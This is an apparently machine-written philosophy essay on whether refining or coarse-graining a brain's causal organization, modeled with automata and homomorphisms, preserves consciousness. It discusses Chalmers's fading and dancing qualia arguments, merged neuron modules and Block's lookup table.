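# Refinement and coarse-graining of a brain's organization, and which of them preserves consciousness

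## Automata, implementation, and finer and coarser descriptions

Functionalism is the view that a system's mental states depend on how its parts affect one another and respond to the outside world, and that the material of the parts matters only insofar as it affects this. Functionalists about consciousness apply the view to experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. For example, seeing red feels a certain way to the person who sees it. If these functionalists are correct, anything with the right causal organization would have the same experiences, even without neurons.

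The phrase "right causal organization" is imprecise, because we can describe a brain's organization in more or less detail. A description could track every molecule, every neuron, only the signals between brain regions, or only how beliefs and desires lead to action. Another system could match a brain on a coarser description but differ from it on a finer one. Functionalists therefore also need to say how much of this detail a system must share with a brain to have the same experience.

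In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) grant that a system's organization fixes its experience, and think that much of the disagreement between theories of consciousness is about the grain at which it does so. Grain means how finely a description divides the system into parts, states and time steps. Their hierarchy has five levels: behavior, computation, internal causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. Theorists differ over which level is critical. In their model, the credence that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the stipulated reading of the evidence and the credences about which level is critical. They present this range to show how sensitive the result is to assumptions, not as an estimate.

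The levels on their list differ in the extent of the system they describe as well as in the amount of detail, since the last level includes the environment. Automata theory has a stricter notion of finer and coarser, which helps isolate the differences in detail.

### A counter with six states

An automaton is an abstract machine defined by its possible states, its inputs and outputs, and a rule that fixes the next state and output from the current state and input. A simple example, leaving outputs aside for now, is a counter with six states, 0 to 5. An input of 1 adds one to the count, which returns to 0 after 5, and an input of 0 leaves the count unchanged. The complete rule has twelve lines, one for each combination of state and input.

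The states of this counter are labels with no internal structure, whereas a brain has parts. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore prefers a richer kind of automaton, the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), which he sets out in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993). The overall state of a CSA is a list of component states. Each component has its own rule, which determines its next state from the current list and the input.

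The six-state counter can be built out of components in more than one way. One design is a kind of odometer, with a component *u* that takes the values 0 and 1 and a component *h* that takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so that the count is 2*h* + *u*. An input of 1 always flips *u*, but it advances *h* only if *u* was at 1, as a carry. Another design uses two wheels, the first with two positions and the second with three, which both advance at every input of 1. The first wheel shows the remainder of the count on division by 2, and the second shows the remainder on division by 3. Each number from 0 to 5 has its own pair of remainders, so the two wheels together fix the count. The two designs are the same counter if we ignore their parts, but they are different CSAs, because *u* affects *h* in the odometer and neither wheel affects the other.

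A functionalist about consciousness might care about differences of this sort. A CSA description specifies how a system is divided into parts, which states each part can be in, and how the parts interact, and Chalmers takes causal organization to consist of these three things. For the brain, he puts the relevant level at "the neural level or higher", depending on how its cognitive mechanisms turn out to work. From here on, "the brain-level automaton" means the automaton that a given brain implements and that other systems have to match. Its components are usually at the level of neurons.

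### What it takes to implement an automaton

A brain is a physical thing and an automaton is a set of rules, so a definition has to connect the two. Chalmers's definition goes as follows. A physical system implements an automaton when there is a mapping *f* from its physical states to the automaton's states, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs, such that the system's reliable causal transitions match the automaton's rule. Write δ(S, I) for the state that the rule assigns to state S and input I. If the physical system is in state *s* and receives input *i*, it must reliably move to some state *s′* with

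f(s′) = δ(f(s), f(i)),

and its outputs must match in the same way. A ratchet wheel with six notches implements the counter if a push always moves it on by one notch and if it otherwise stays put.

The word "reliably" responds to Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton without inputs and outputs. Putnam reasoned that one can label the successive moments of a rock's existence with whatever sequence of states the automaton goes through. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answered that such a labeling captures only a single run. He argued that implementation requires a mapping that covers all of the automaton's states, and a system that would make the right transition from any of them, including those that never come up in that run. He remarks that a videotape of someone's life goes through the right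 sequence but is not a cognitive system.

Even these clauses allow contrived implementations of automata without parts, which is a large part of the reason for moving to CSAs. To implement a CSA, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component. The pair of free-running wheels therefore does not implement the odometer, since its three-position wheel advances at every 1, whereas *h* advances only on a carry. Chalmers shows that without the requirement of distinct regions, anything that implemented the flattened version of a CSA would also implement the CSA, so the division into parts would not affect what counts as an implementation. With the requirement, the constraints on an implementation multiply quickly as components are added. A CSA with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10^1000 overall states, and each state constrains what the system would do next.

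### Merging states, and when it works

Suppose an observer of the counter tracks only the state's remainder on division by 3. This groups the states into three blocks, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. An input of 1 takes every state in {0, 3} into {1, 4}, every state in {1, 4} into {2, 5}, and every state in {2, 5} back into {0, 3}. The current block and the input always determine the next block, so the blocks themselves form an automaton, a counter with three states. Remainders on division by 2 also work, because an input of 1 always switches the state between odd and even.

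Merging neighboring states of the counter gives an incomplete record of it, not a three-state automaton. If we merge 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and 4 with 5, an input of 1 takes the count from 0 to 1, which is in the same block, but from 1 to 2, which is in the next block. An observer who knows only that the count is 0 or 1 therefore cannot tell whether the input will change the block.

A coarse description is closed when its next state depends on nothing that it has merged or left out. Coarse-graining means merging an automaton's states in such a way that the result is closed, and mathematicians call the map from the old states to the new ones a homomorphism. The simpler automaton is then an image of the original one, and the original is a refinement of its image. In symbols, *h* is a coarse-graining of M onto N when, for every state S and input I of M,

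h(δ_M(S, I)) = δ_N(h(S), h(I)).

One may merge inputs and outputs along with the states, which is why *h* applies to I as well.

Closure is harder to satisfy than it may look. Six states can be sorted into blocks in 203 ways, but if the inputs stay distinct, only four of those ways pass for the counter: every state on its own, the remainders by 3, the remainders by 2, and a single block containing all six. These four can't all be ranked from fine to coarse. The remainder by 3 does not determine the remainder by 2, or the other way round, so neither of those images is an image of the other. Someone who claims that a coarser version of the brain's organization is enough for its experience still has to say which one.

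A random automaton can be a decent statistical model of a system without being an image of it. In each pair of neighbors in the failed merging, one state leaves the block at the next input of 1 and the other stays, so we could try a random automaton that moves to the next block with probability one half at each 1. Its long-run average would be right, but it would sometimes leave on two consecutive 1s and sometimes stay for five, while the counter leaves its block at exactly every second 1. The counter does not implement this automaton, because it has no state from which it moves to the next block with probability one half.

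Brains probably lack exact closure at every level above the microscopic. Chalmers discusses a similar problem when he asks whether automata with discrete states can capture a brain whose quantities vary continuously. He concedes that a discrete simulation may not reproduce what a given brain does on a given occasion, but he argues that it would still produce behavior the brain might have produced with slightly different background noise. He thinks this is all a functionalist needs. He may well be right, but this is a judgment about which differences matter to a mind, and it does not follow from the mathematics of automata.

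### Why implementing the finer automaton brings the coarser one with it

Let a physical system P implement M by way of the mapping *f*, and let *h* be a coarse-graining of M onto N. Send each physical state first to M by *f*, and from there to N by *h*. When P is in state *s* and receives input *i*, it reliably moves to a state *s′* with f(s′) = δ_M(f(s), f(i)), because it implements M. Apply *h* to both sides:

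h(f(s′)) = h(δ_M(f(s), f(i))) = δ_N(h(f(s)), h(f(i))).

The second step is the closure condition. The result is the definition of implementation for N, with *h* applied after *f* as the mapping. The same reasoning applies to outputs. P needs no additional machinery, since the transitions that make it an implementation of M already make it an implementation of N.

A device that implements a coarser automaton need not implement the finer one. The six-state counter is an image of a twelve-state counter, obtained by merging 0 with 6, 1 with 7 and so on. An idealized device with exactly six physical states can implement the six-state counter but not the twelve-state one. Implementing the larger counter requires a mapping from physical states that reaches all twelve formal states, and because each physical state maps to one formal state, six physical states can reach at most six. A real device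 with more physical states might also implement the larger counter, but implementing the smaller one does not guarantee this.

Chalmers regards it as ordinary for a system that implements a finer automaton to implement coarser ones too. "Any system implementing some complex computation will simultaneously be implementing many simpler computations", he writes. The machine on his desk, for example, runs a text editor, a clock program and various sub-computations of these all at once. Which automata it implements is an objective matter, and an observer chooses only which of them to talk about.

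### Coarsening an automaton that has parts

A CSA has more to coarsen than a list of states. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a mathematical treatment of when one causal model simplifies another, distinguishes three simplifying operations. Any simplification that is "constructive", in the paper's terms, is equivalent to some combination of these operations.

Value merge combines some of the values a component can take, as when one reads a six-position dial only as odd or even. Variable merge treats several components as one. Applied to the pair of free-running wheels, it yields a single component with six values. The number of overall states stays the same, but the description no longer shows that two separate parts produce them. Marginalization drops components and links whatever acted on them directly to whatever they acted on.

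All three must pass the closure test to yield a coarse-graining, and the odometer shows how easily dropping a component can fail it. If we drop *h*, the result is closed, because *u* flips at each input of 1 whatever the value of *h*. Dropping *u* instead gives the blocks {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, which failed above, since *h* changes only when it receives a carry from *u*. In the same way, whether a simplified model of a brain can leave something out depends on whether the remaining parts respond to it.

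The proof about implementation extends fairly easily from plain automata to CSAs. Merging a component's values leaves the component in its physical region, treating two components as one joins their regions, and dropping a component means ignoring its region.

Descriptions can also be finer or coarser in time. Suppose a signal passes from one component to another through a relay. If we leave the relay out of the description, the second component depends on what the first was doing two steps earlier, and we have to lengthen the time step to restore closure. We can also lengthen the counter's time step by looking at it after every second input and treating each pair of inputs as one. Chalmers mentions choices of this kind, such as whether a Turing machine makes one transition or two when it writes a symbol and moves its head, and thinks they matter little. That seems right for implementation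 in general, but it is less clear for experience, which has a time course of its own.

### One system, several causal structures

Chalmers summarizes his account by calling the relation between an automaton and a system that implements it an isomorphism, an exact one-to-one match of structure. The philosopher and computer scientist Matthias Scheutz objected, in *Computational versus Causal Complexity* (2001), that no account of implementation based on isomorphism is tenable. The difficulty appears in Chalmers's own definition, where the mapping *f* normally sends many physical states to one state of the automaton, which makes it a homomorphism rather than an isomorphism.

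Scheutz wanted to replace isomorphism with a relation called bisimulation. Suppose the six-state counter has a lamp that flashes whenever an input of 1 brings the count to 0 or 3, and a three-state counter has a lamp that flashes at each return to 0. If both start at 0 and receive the same inputs, they will always flash together. The two are bisimilar because their states can be paired so that, given the same input, paired states always produce the same output and move on to paired states. Scheutz accepted that this account cannot distinguish bisimilar systems that are isomorphic from those that are not, and he concluded that computational complexity and causal complexity can differ. He thought that computationalism was unaffected and that the consequences for functionalism needed more work. Those consequences could be considerable, because if implementing the three-state lamp counter is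 equivalent to implementing the six-state one, much of the asymmetry between finer and coarser automata disappears wherever their outputs agree.

Chalmers replied in 2012, in the journal issue devoted to his paper, that a physical system has several causal structures, because grouping its states more finely or more coarsely gives a different pattern of reliable transitions. The automaton is isomorphic to one of these structures and an image of the finer ones. This fits his claim in the paper that there is no canonical mapping from a physical object to "the" computation it performs. The reply seems to repair the definition. But if a brain has several causal structures, functionalists need some account of which one its experience depends on, and the phrase "the brain's causal organization" does not pick one out.

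### Three views about grain

On the refinement-only view, a system keeps the brain's experience only if it implements the brain-level automaton or a refinement of it. On the coarse-graining view, implementing some properly coarser image of the brain-level automaton is enough. On the single-grain view, some further criterion picks out one grain in each system and only the automaton at that grain counts, so neither adding nor removing detail is guaranteed to preserve experience.

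Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance holds that systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. This does not imply the refinement-only view, because the principle gives a sufficient condition for having an experience and leaves open whether something less would also be enough. His phrase "or higher" is also compatible with the coarse-graining view.

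Suppose that implementing M is sufficient, by the laws of nature, for a certain experience. (Chalmers allows that a system with the same organization and no experience is conceivable.) Any system that implements a refinement of M also implements M, by the proof above, so it has the experience. Refinement therefore preserves experience. This leaves open whether refinement can also add experience. Chalmers suggests that a computer running two independent AI programs, each sufficient for a mind, would have two minds, and that mental properties therefore belong to a system paired with an automaton. An automaton and its refinement are not independent, but if the refinement were sufficient for a different experience, a system that implemented it would have both experiences, and we would have to decide whether they belong to one subject or two.

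People drawn to the single-grain view resist the argument by denying its premise. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) defines implementation much as Chalmers does but argues that it is not enough. An observer might use some clever code to group a system's physical states so that the groups follow the transitions of M across all the relevant inputs, even though the divisions between groups make no difference to how the system itself behaves under perturbation. The paper therefore requires the states to be the system's own, a condition it calls intrinsic realization. A companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), argues that many grains are compatible with one abstract description, so an independent criterion has to select the grain at which the system's causal organization operates. Kanai and Ma present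 this as a further constraint on organizational invariance, not a rejection of it. But the easy argument for refinement fails once such a criterion is in place, because anyone who adds detail below M has to check that the criterion still selects M.

The coarse-graining view needs its own argument even if the premise about M is true. Calling an image N sufficient for the brain's experience means that every system that implements N has that experience, however it fills in the details that N leaves out. This doesn't follow from M being sufficient.

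There is also a limit to how coarse a description can be and still preserve experience. If all the states of an automaton are merged into a single block, and its inputs and outputs are merged in the same way, the result is trivially closed because every transition leads back to that block. The one-state automaton is therefore an image of every automaton, and, as Chalmers notes, every physical system implements it. If every coarse-graining preserved experience, a rock would have the experience of each brain in the world. Much finer descriptions can also be too coarse. If a brain sees red in one state and green in another, an image that merges the two states cannot determine which experience a system is having. Any image that is sufficient for the brain's experience must keep apart all the states in which that experience differs.

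Defenders of coarse-graining therefore need somewhere to stop, and behavior is an obvious candidate. In the 1996 paper Chalmers formulates a principle he calls plausible. If a cognitive system implements two finite automata that are each sufficient to produce its behavior, and the more complex one implements the simpler one, then the system's cognitive properties arise from the simpler one, and the added structure is irrelevant. By a standard theorem, any two finite automata with the same dependence of outputs on inputs implement a common simpler automaton with that same dependence. For the lamp counters, this is the three-state automaton. Together, the principle and the theorem imply that any two systems that behave alike in all possible circumstances have the same cognitive properties, which makes functionalism a form of behaviorism. Chalmers concludes that functionalists must give up either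 the principle or the idea that automata without parts are the basis of cognition.

Kanai and Ma arrive at the same minimal automaton by merging any two states that would produce the same outputs under every possible future sequence of inputs. They judge the result too coarse for consciousness because it does not distinguish a lookup table from a system with internal feedback when the two behave alike. Adding parts to the automaton, as Chalmers does, avoids behaviorism but does not determine how many parts one has to keep. The principle about irrelevant detail extends naturally to CSAs, and anyone who accepts the extension needs a reason to keep more structure than the behavior requires.

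The refinement-only view has a similar but less discussed difficulty. A neuron-level automaton is already a coarse description. So far as it is closed, it is an image of some finer automaton that tracks ion channels and molecules, and holders of the view accept merging those finer states. Chalmers ignores very fine differences because he finds it implausible that mental processes depend on the tenth decimal place of an analog quantity, since noise would wash out anything so precise. That is a fair reason for ignoring the tenth decimal place, but it does not obviously show that merging is harmless up to the level of the neuron but not beyond it.

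Each of these views can be about whether a system is conscious at all or about whether it has the same experience as the brain. Chalmers draws a distinction of this kind when he separates automata whose every implementation has a mind from automata whose every implementation has some particular mental property. The restriction about red and green bears only on sameness of experience. An image of the brain-level automaton that merged two shades of red could not be sufficient for the original experience, but it might be sufficient for there being something it is like to be the system. The point about rocks counts against unlimited coarse-graining on either question, unless one accepts that everything is conscious. So someone could consistently hold the coarse-graining view about being conscious at all and the refinement-only view about having the same experience.

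## Silicon chips in place of neurons

The best-known arguments for organizational invariance rest on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips. Several philosophers discussed such replacements before Chalmers. Cuda (1985), for instance, did so in arguing against John Searle's view that conscious states require the right material. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) built two arguments on the scenario, one about whether the person would remain conscious and one about whether her experiences would stay the same.

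The principle he defends applies to systems that share a functional organization "at a fine enough grain". He counts a grain as fine enough if it determines the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. He thinks the neural level is probably fine enough for the brain, "although a coarser level might also work". The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin might share someone's organization but not her experiences.

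### Two refinements of one automaton

A replacement chip does the same job as a neuron, but with transistors instead of ion channels, and their internal states presumably don't correspond. In that case, if one automaton tracked the molecules of the original brain and another tracked the circuits of the silicon brain, neither would be an image of the other. Both would have the neural-level automaton as an image.

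Two counters can be related in the same way. A six-state counter and a nine-state counter both reduce to a three-state counter if we keep only the remainder on division by 3. But neither is an image of the other, because merging the states of a nine-state counter can only give a counter with nine, three or one states. A machine that responded only to the remainder would run equally well with either counter.

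The brain and its silicon copy are therefore two refinements of the same neural-level automaton, and organizational invariance implies that implementing this automaton is enough for the experience. This means that coarse-graining preserves experience if we start from a molecular description of the brain, but only that refinement preserves it if we start from the automaton.

### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a red uniform looks to someone. Chalmers begins by assuming the opposite of what he wants to show, that a silicon system called Robot has the same neural-level organization as he does but no experience. A series of small changes leads from him to Robot. First a chip replaces one neuron, with tiny transducers that convert electrical signals and ions into digital signals and back. Then a second chip replaces a neighboring neuron, and a digital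 link replaces the transducers between the two chips. The silicon region grows in this way until no neurons are left, and the organization stays the same throughout.

Somewhere along the series experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience, and a surgeon could turn the field on and off by switching between the neuron and the chip. This would require a jump in the laws of nature at an arbitrary point, unlike any we know of. If the critical neuron were itself replaced in small steps, a few molecules would make the difference.

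The other possibility is that experience fades. Joe, a hypothetical person halfway along the series, is watching a basketball game. He exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, just as the original person would, but he sees something like tepid pink and hears a distant rumble. If judgments depend on functional organization, Joe also judges that his experiences are vivid. He is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he experiences, and he has no way of finding out.

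People's experiences fade as they fall asleep, but their functioning changes too. Some blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers attributes this to damage in how they form beliefs, and Joe has no such damage. Chalmers concludes that it is more plausible that Robot is conscious.

Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realizes that she is going blind but hears her own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce this realization. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported the belief that everything looked normal, and the chips copy the neurons they replaced. A new belief would have to be independent of everything happening in the brain.

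*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the replacement argument as an induction: replacing one neuron with a chip makes a negligible difference, so experience survives the first replacement and, by repetition, all of them. The same form of argument could be used to conclude that a single grain of sand is a heap. The fading argument avoids this problem because it leaves open that experience might decline by degrees, and is based instead on what the intermediate cases would then be like.

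This leaves open which experiences Robot has. Someone halfway toward seeing blue where others see red could still be right about how intense his experiences are and which of them differ from one another, so nobody in the series would be like Joe.

### Dancing qualia

The second argument addresses this gap. Suppose that a person sees red where her silicon counterpart sees blue, and that a series of systems connects them, each with another tenth of the brain replaced. Red and blue differ too much for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. Two neighboring systems in the series must therefore have noticeably different experiences, even though they differ in at most a tenth of their makeup.

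Chalmers then imagines installing the silicon version of that tenth in the first system as a backup, with a switch that selects which of the two circuits interacts with the rest of the brain. Flipping the switch turns the first system into the second, apart from an idle circuit, so the apple on the desk changes from red to blue in the person's experience. Flipping it repeatedly makes her experience alternate between the two colors. But her functional organization is the same in both positions, so she carries on as before and reports no change. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person paying full attention could fail to notice this. The argument also works if the second circuit would make her experience faint or absent.

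He concedes some loopholes. Very similar shades could still swap places, since nobody would notice. Experience might also depend on the system's speed or history, which the switch can't vary, or it might change unnoticed at the edge of attention. The figure of a tenth is also somewhat arbitrary. He suggests that 20 or 25 percent might be acceptable, but not half, because one might then say that the switch creates a new person who has nothing to compare her experience with. He once thought this argument made the stronger case against absent qualia, but he now prefers the fading argument, as Mogensen (2025) notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*.

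Chalmers supports his argument by pointing out that the molecules in a neuron change constantly while its function stays the same. If such details affected experience, our own qualia might be dancing all the time without our knowledge. He says that the only principled place to draw a line is "at the functional level". But he also says that a physical system has functional organization at many levels, so his point gives us a reason to ignore what lies below the neuron but no reason to stop at the neuron.

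### One chip for many neurons

Suppose that one chip replaces two neighboring neurons. If the chip records each neuron's state in a separate part, the system still implements the neural-level automaton. But the rest of the brain receives only the pair's outputs, so an engineer could build a simpler chip that gives the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs without representing the two neurons separately.

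The odometer shows how much structure can disappear in this way. Suppose it has the lamp that flashes when the count reaches 0 or 3. Its components *h* and *u* are both 0 at the first count and both 1 at the second, so the lamp depends on both of them. The three-state lamp counter has only one component but flashes at the same times. If the rest of a machine responds only to the lamp, we can replace the odometer with the counter. This puts one component in place of two interacting ones without changing how anything outside the device behaves.

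Each such swap is a coarse-graining of the whole system. Two states of a module can merge if they would lead to the same outputs whatever inputs came next. The result is closed, because the rest of the system depends on the module only through its outputs. Replacing a column of cortex (a small cluster of neurons) and then a whole region gives a chain of images, each at least as coarse as the one before. If one module replaces the entire brain, the only structure guaranteed to remain is the minimal automaton with the brain's input-output behavior.

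Both arguments seem to apply to lean modules too. Suppose we put a lean module beside the original tissue in a person's visual cortex, with a switch between them, and that her judgments about her experience form elsewhere in her brain. The parts that form those judgments receive the same signals in either position, so she will notice nothing when we flip the switch. If it is incredible that her experience could go from red to blue when the chips copy each neuron, it seems about as incredible when one chip copies only the region's outputs. Similarly, if lean modules made her vision fade, she would sincerely insist that it was vivid, and she would be in Joe's position. Anyone convinced by the arguments about silicon therefore has a reason to accept some coarse-graining.

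This changes when a module includes the parts that form the judgments. Replacing each neuron with its own chip preserves the whole organization, so on a functional account Joe's judgments survive wherever in the brain they are. A lean module guarantees only that he keeps saying the same things. If there is no longer a judgment behind the words, no judgment is mistaken, and the absurdity disappears. Someone who thinks that believing is just being disposed to act and speak in certain ways will disagree, because on that view the judgment survives any amount of merging and the fading argument still applies.

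The argument against a sudden loss of experience, that a tiny change shouldn't have an enormous effect, also depends on each step being small. But the leanest chip for 1,001 neurons might have quite a different design from the leanest chip for 1,000. Installing it would mean replacing the whole module, so a sudden loss at that point would be less mysterious.

The dancing argument has a limit even if we set aside the question of where judgments form. Suppose that ten lean modules each take over a tenth of the brain. Merging them in pairs changes a fifth of the brain at a time, which is within the range Chalmers is willing to consider. Merging two of the resulting five modules would change two fifths, and the worry about creating a new person would then be hard to dismiss. So the argument might support merging down to about five modules, but probably not to one. It would also use fifteen switches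 instead of ten, giving unnoticeable differences more chances to add up.

### What would stop the series

Read literally, the behavior-fixing clause places no limit on the series. Every system in it has an organization that determines the person's behavioral dispositions, and the original brain shares that organization, since it implements every image of its own automaton. The principle therefore implies that they all have the same experiences. Mogensen acknowledges in a footnote that coarser replacements might preserve "fine-grained" organization as the principle defines it. Applied to the coarsest system in the series, this reasoning leads back to the behaviorism that Chalmers wanted to avoid when he argued that automata need parts.

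In his paper on computation, Chalmers sets a stricter condition, asking for a level "fine enough to determine the causation of behavior". A lean module could fail this condition, because it reproduces a region's effects on the rest of the brain but not necessarily the process inside the region that produced them. This condition looks closer to what he needs, but someone would still have to explain what makes a process part of the causation of behavior when a simpler process could have replaced it unnoticed.

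In his discussion of Searle's Chinese room, where a person follows written rules for manipulating symbols, Chalmers imagines little demons taking over the work of the neurons. One demon then replaces two neighboring demons, and so on until a single demon does everything. In the 1995 version, Chalmers specifies that the demons leave written records of each component's state. The system therefore has fewer demons but just as many component states, so it still implements the neural-level automaton. The lean series throws the records away, so the passage doesn't endorse that series, though it can look like it does. Chalmers remarks in parentheses that a simulation above the neural level would share a coarser organization with the brain, but he doesn't argue that this would be enough for the same experience.

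Someone who accepts the silicon neurons but wants to stop the series could say that experience depends on the separate component states, and that a person could lose some of it without noticing. But the case for silicon neurons relied on such unnoticed losses being implausible, so she would need to explain why they become plausible when internal organization changes and not when only the material does. She could answer that introspection is part of the organization, so it can miss a change in another part that still sends it the same signals. But someone who thinks that neurons matter because of their biology can make the same point about a silicon part.

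Mallah's argument about partial brains gives an independent reason to doubt that such errors are impossible. He considers a series of cases in which parts of a brain are missing and the remaining tissue receives exactly the signals the missing parts would have sent. He argues that consciousness must gradually vanish, "not by fading but by becoming more and more partial". If so, the tissue that forms judgments about experiences could go on working normally after some of those experiences have gone. A lean chip, unlike a missing part, responds correctly to every possible input, but the judging tissue has the same evidence in both cases. Anyone who accepts Mallah's conclusion therefore can't rule out a loss of experience from lean chips merely because the person would be wrong about it.

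Integrated information theory (IIT), which ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another, gives a principled reason to stop before merging neurons into modules. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that, under IIT, two systems can have the same input-output behavior, and even the same transitions between overall states, but differ in consciousness because their components interact differently. Merging neurons could clearly change the interactions in a way that affects consciousness.

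But the theory also casts doubt on whether consciousness survives some replacements in which every neuron keeps a counterpart. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes nanobots that send each neuron's inputs to an external computer, which simulates the neuron, and then pass the results on to other neurons. Functionalism implies that consciousness persists throughout. The paper argues that two proponents of IIT, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, are committed to saying that it gradually fades, even though a patient who believed in IIT would keep insisting that he was conscious. They avoid the slide toward lean modules but have to accept that someone like Joe is possible.

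### Replies to the fading argument

Some philosophers are willing to accept that Joe is possible. Mogensen reports that Ned Block argues Joe does have a pathology, because the processes he uses to introspect are misfiring. Saying that Joe must be healthy because his organization is intact assumes that only organization matters. This objection seems correct but limited. Mogensen grants that the premise about introspection needs a firmer basis, although he expects that someone could find one.

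Others defend a sudden loss. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024) suppose that the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where *L* tracks the number of active neurons. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the steady values of *H*. As *L* falls, the stable nonzero value declines smoothly to about 0.71 at *L* = −1/4. Just below that point zero is the only steady value left, so a tiny decrease in *L* can extinguish a fairly vivid experience. Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. He also points out that *H* still passes through all the intermediate values on its way to zero. The example shows that a small cause can have a large effect without any jump in the laws, but it doesn't remove faded experience altogether.

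In his own reply, Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden loss and faded experience. He considers a biological theory on which an experience is a pattern of activity in neural tissue, much as water is liquid H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern keeps its form but becomes less and less clearly *brain* activity. In the middle of the series, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the brain-wide pattern that constitutes his vivid experience of the basketball game, and so it is indeterminate whether he has that experience. He determinately has no other experience, so he doesn't see tepid pink.

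Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers gradually replace with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, the series contains no pair of neighbors for which it is determinately true that the first has E and the second lacks it. It also contains no one who is determinately conscious and badly mistaken about what the experience is like.

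Philosophers who think vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries will say there is a last system with the vivid experience. For them, Mogensen has another analogy, in which someone writes a sentence about a person's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until no sentence is left. Similarly, an experience might keep its content while the physical state that carries it degrades.

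The order of replacement creates a further problem. If surgeons replace all the visual neurons first, a biological theory seems to imply that Joe loses his sight and keeps his other experiences. He would then be blind without noticing, and the fading argument would apply again. Mogensen therefore assumes neural holism, the view that parts of the brain-wide pattern support experience only as parts of such a pattern. On this view, the nonvisual parts can't remain determinately conscious on their own while the status of the whole is unclear.

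Mogensen derives this from a more general holism about consciousness, which Chalmers accepts with some caveats. Holism is controversial, but Mogensen argues that rejecting it may not save the fading argument. A main reason to doubt holism is the theory that local activity in visual areas is enough for visual experience. Such activity might be unavailable for report, so the theory also casts doubt on the fading argument's premise that rational people know what they are experiencing. In the 2024 working paper, Mogensen wrote that he had "certainly not refuted" the fading argument. He was confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but repeatedly changed his mind about whether he could believe the holism.

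A commenter in an online discussion of Mogensen's working paper worried about added detail. He was inclined to think that artificial neurons could in principle preserve consciousness, depending on what they were like. He was less sure about simulations in which a central loop drives every change of state, though he didn't find this decisive. If a system with such a loop still implements the brain-level automaton, his worry is about whether implementing that automaton is enough for consciousness.

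Someone who wants to stop the lean series could also use Mogensen's strategy. They could say that an experience is a brain-wide pattern of interaction among neuron-sized parts, and that it is vague how many of those parts can merge before the pattern is gone. Holism would again rule out losing only vision when the visual areas merge first. This would make the refinement-only view consistent with the premise about introspection, but it wouldn't show that neuron-sized parts matter in the first place. The strategy also doesn't answer the dancing argument against inverted qualia, in which both systems are determinately conscious and one sees red where the other sees blue.

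## A lookup table that records every input

A lean chip keeps only the information about its past inputs that it needs to produce its future outputs. Another machine could produce the same outputs while keeping a complete record of its inputs. Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) as a counterexample to the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it.

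### Block's machine

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they imitate a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it and types the second sentence from one of them, chosen at random. After the person's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. In another version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree and store one reply at each branch.

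Block thinks that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers thought of every clever remark in advance, and the machine only retrieves it. His main objection is that its processing lacks any richness, and he thinks the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident. He argues that the same method could control a whole robot, because a being with finely digitized senses can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a finite time.

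The machine would be absurdly large. Block allows for 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences an hour, which gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay on giant lookup tables, gives 7.6 × 10^585 entries for conversations of only twenty remarks, each with ten words from an 850-word vocabulary. Block replies to the objection about size that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is.

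His argument concerns intelligence, in the sense of thought or reason, and he doesn't try to show that the machine has no experiences. Many people would find a conscious lookup table at least as hard to accept as an intelligent one. Functionalists who doubt that the table is conscious need to find something in the brain's organization that the table lacks, which is harder than it seems.

### Why the table is a refinement

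The tree version is easier to compare with a particular person, because the other version makes random choices, so the inputs alone don't determine its replies. Block allows that the programmers might use a physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. Suppose they do, and let M be her brain-level automaton, treating it as deterministic and ignoring how it divides into components. For every sequence of inputs, the tree stores the output that M would give.

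*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. This objection has less force against a table compiled from M, since Aunt Bertha and the table would give the same output to every input within the period the table covers.

The state of the table is the history of its inputs so far. If the history is *w* and the next input is I, the table moves to the longer history *w*I. Let *h*(*w*) be the state that M would reach from its starting state after the inputs in *w*. Then

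h(wI) = δ_M(h(w), I),

because giving M the inputs in *w*I is the same as giving it those in *w* and then I. This is the closure condition, and the outputs match too, because the programmers copied them from M. The table is therefore a refinement of M.

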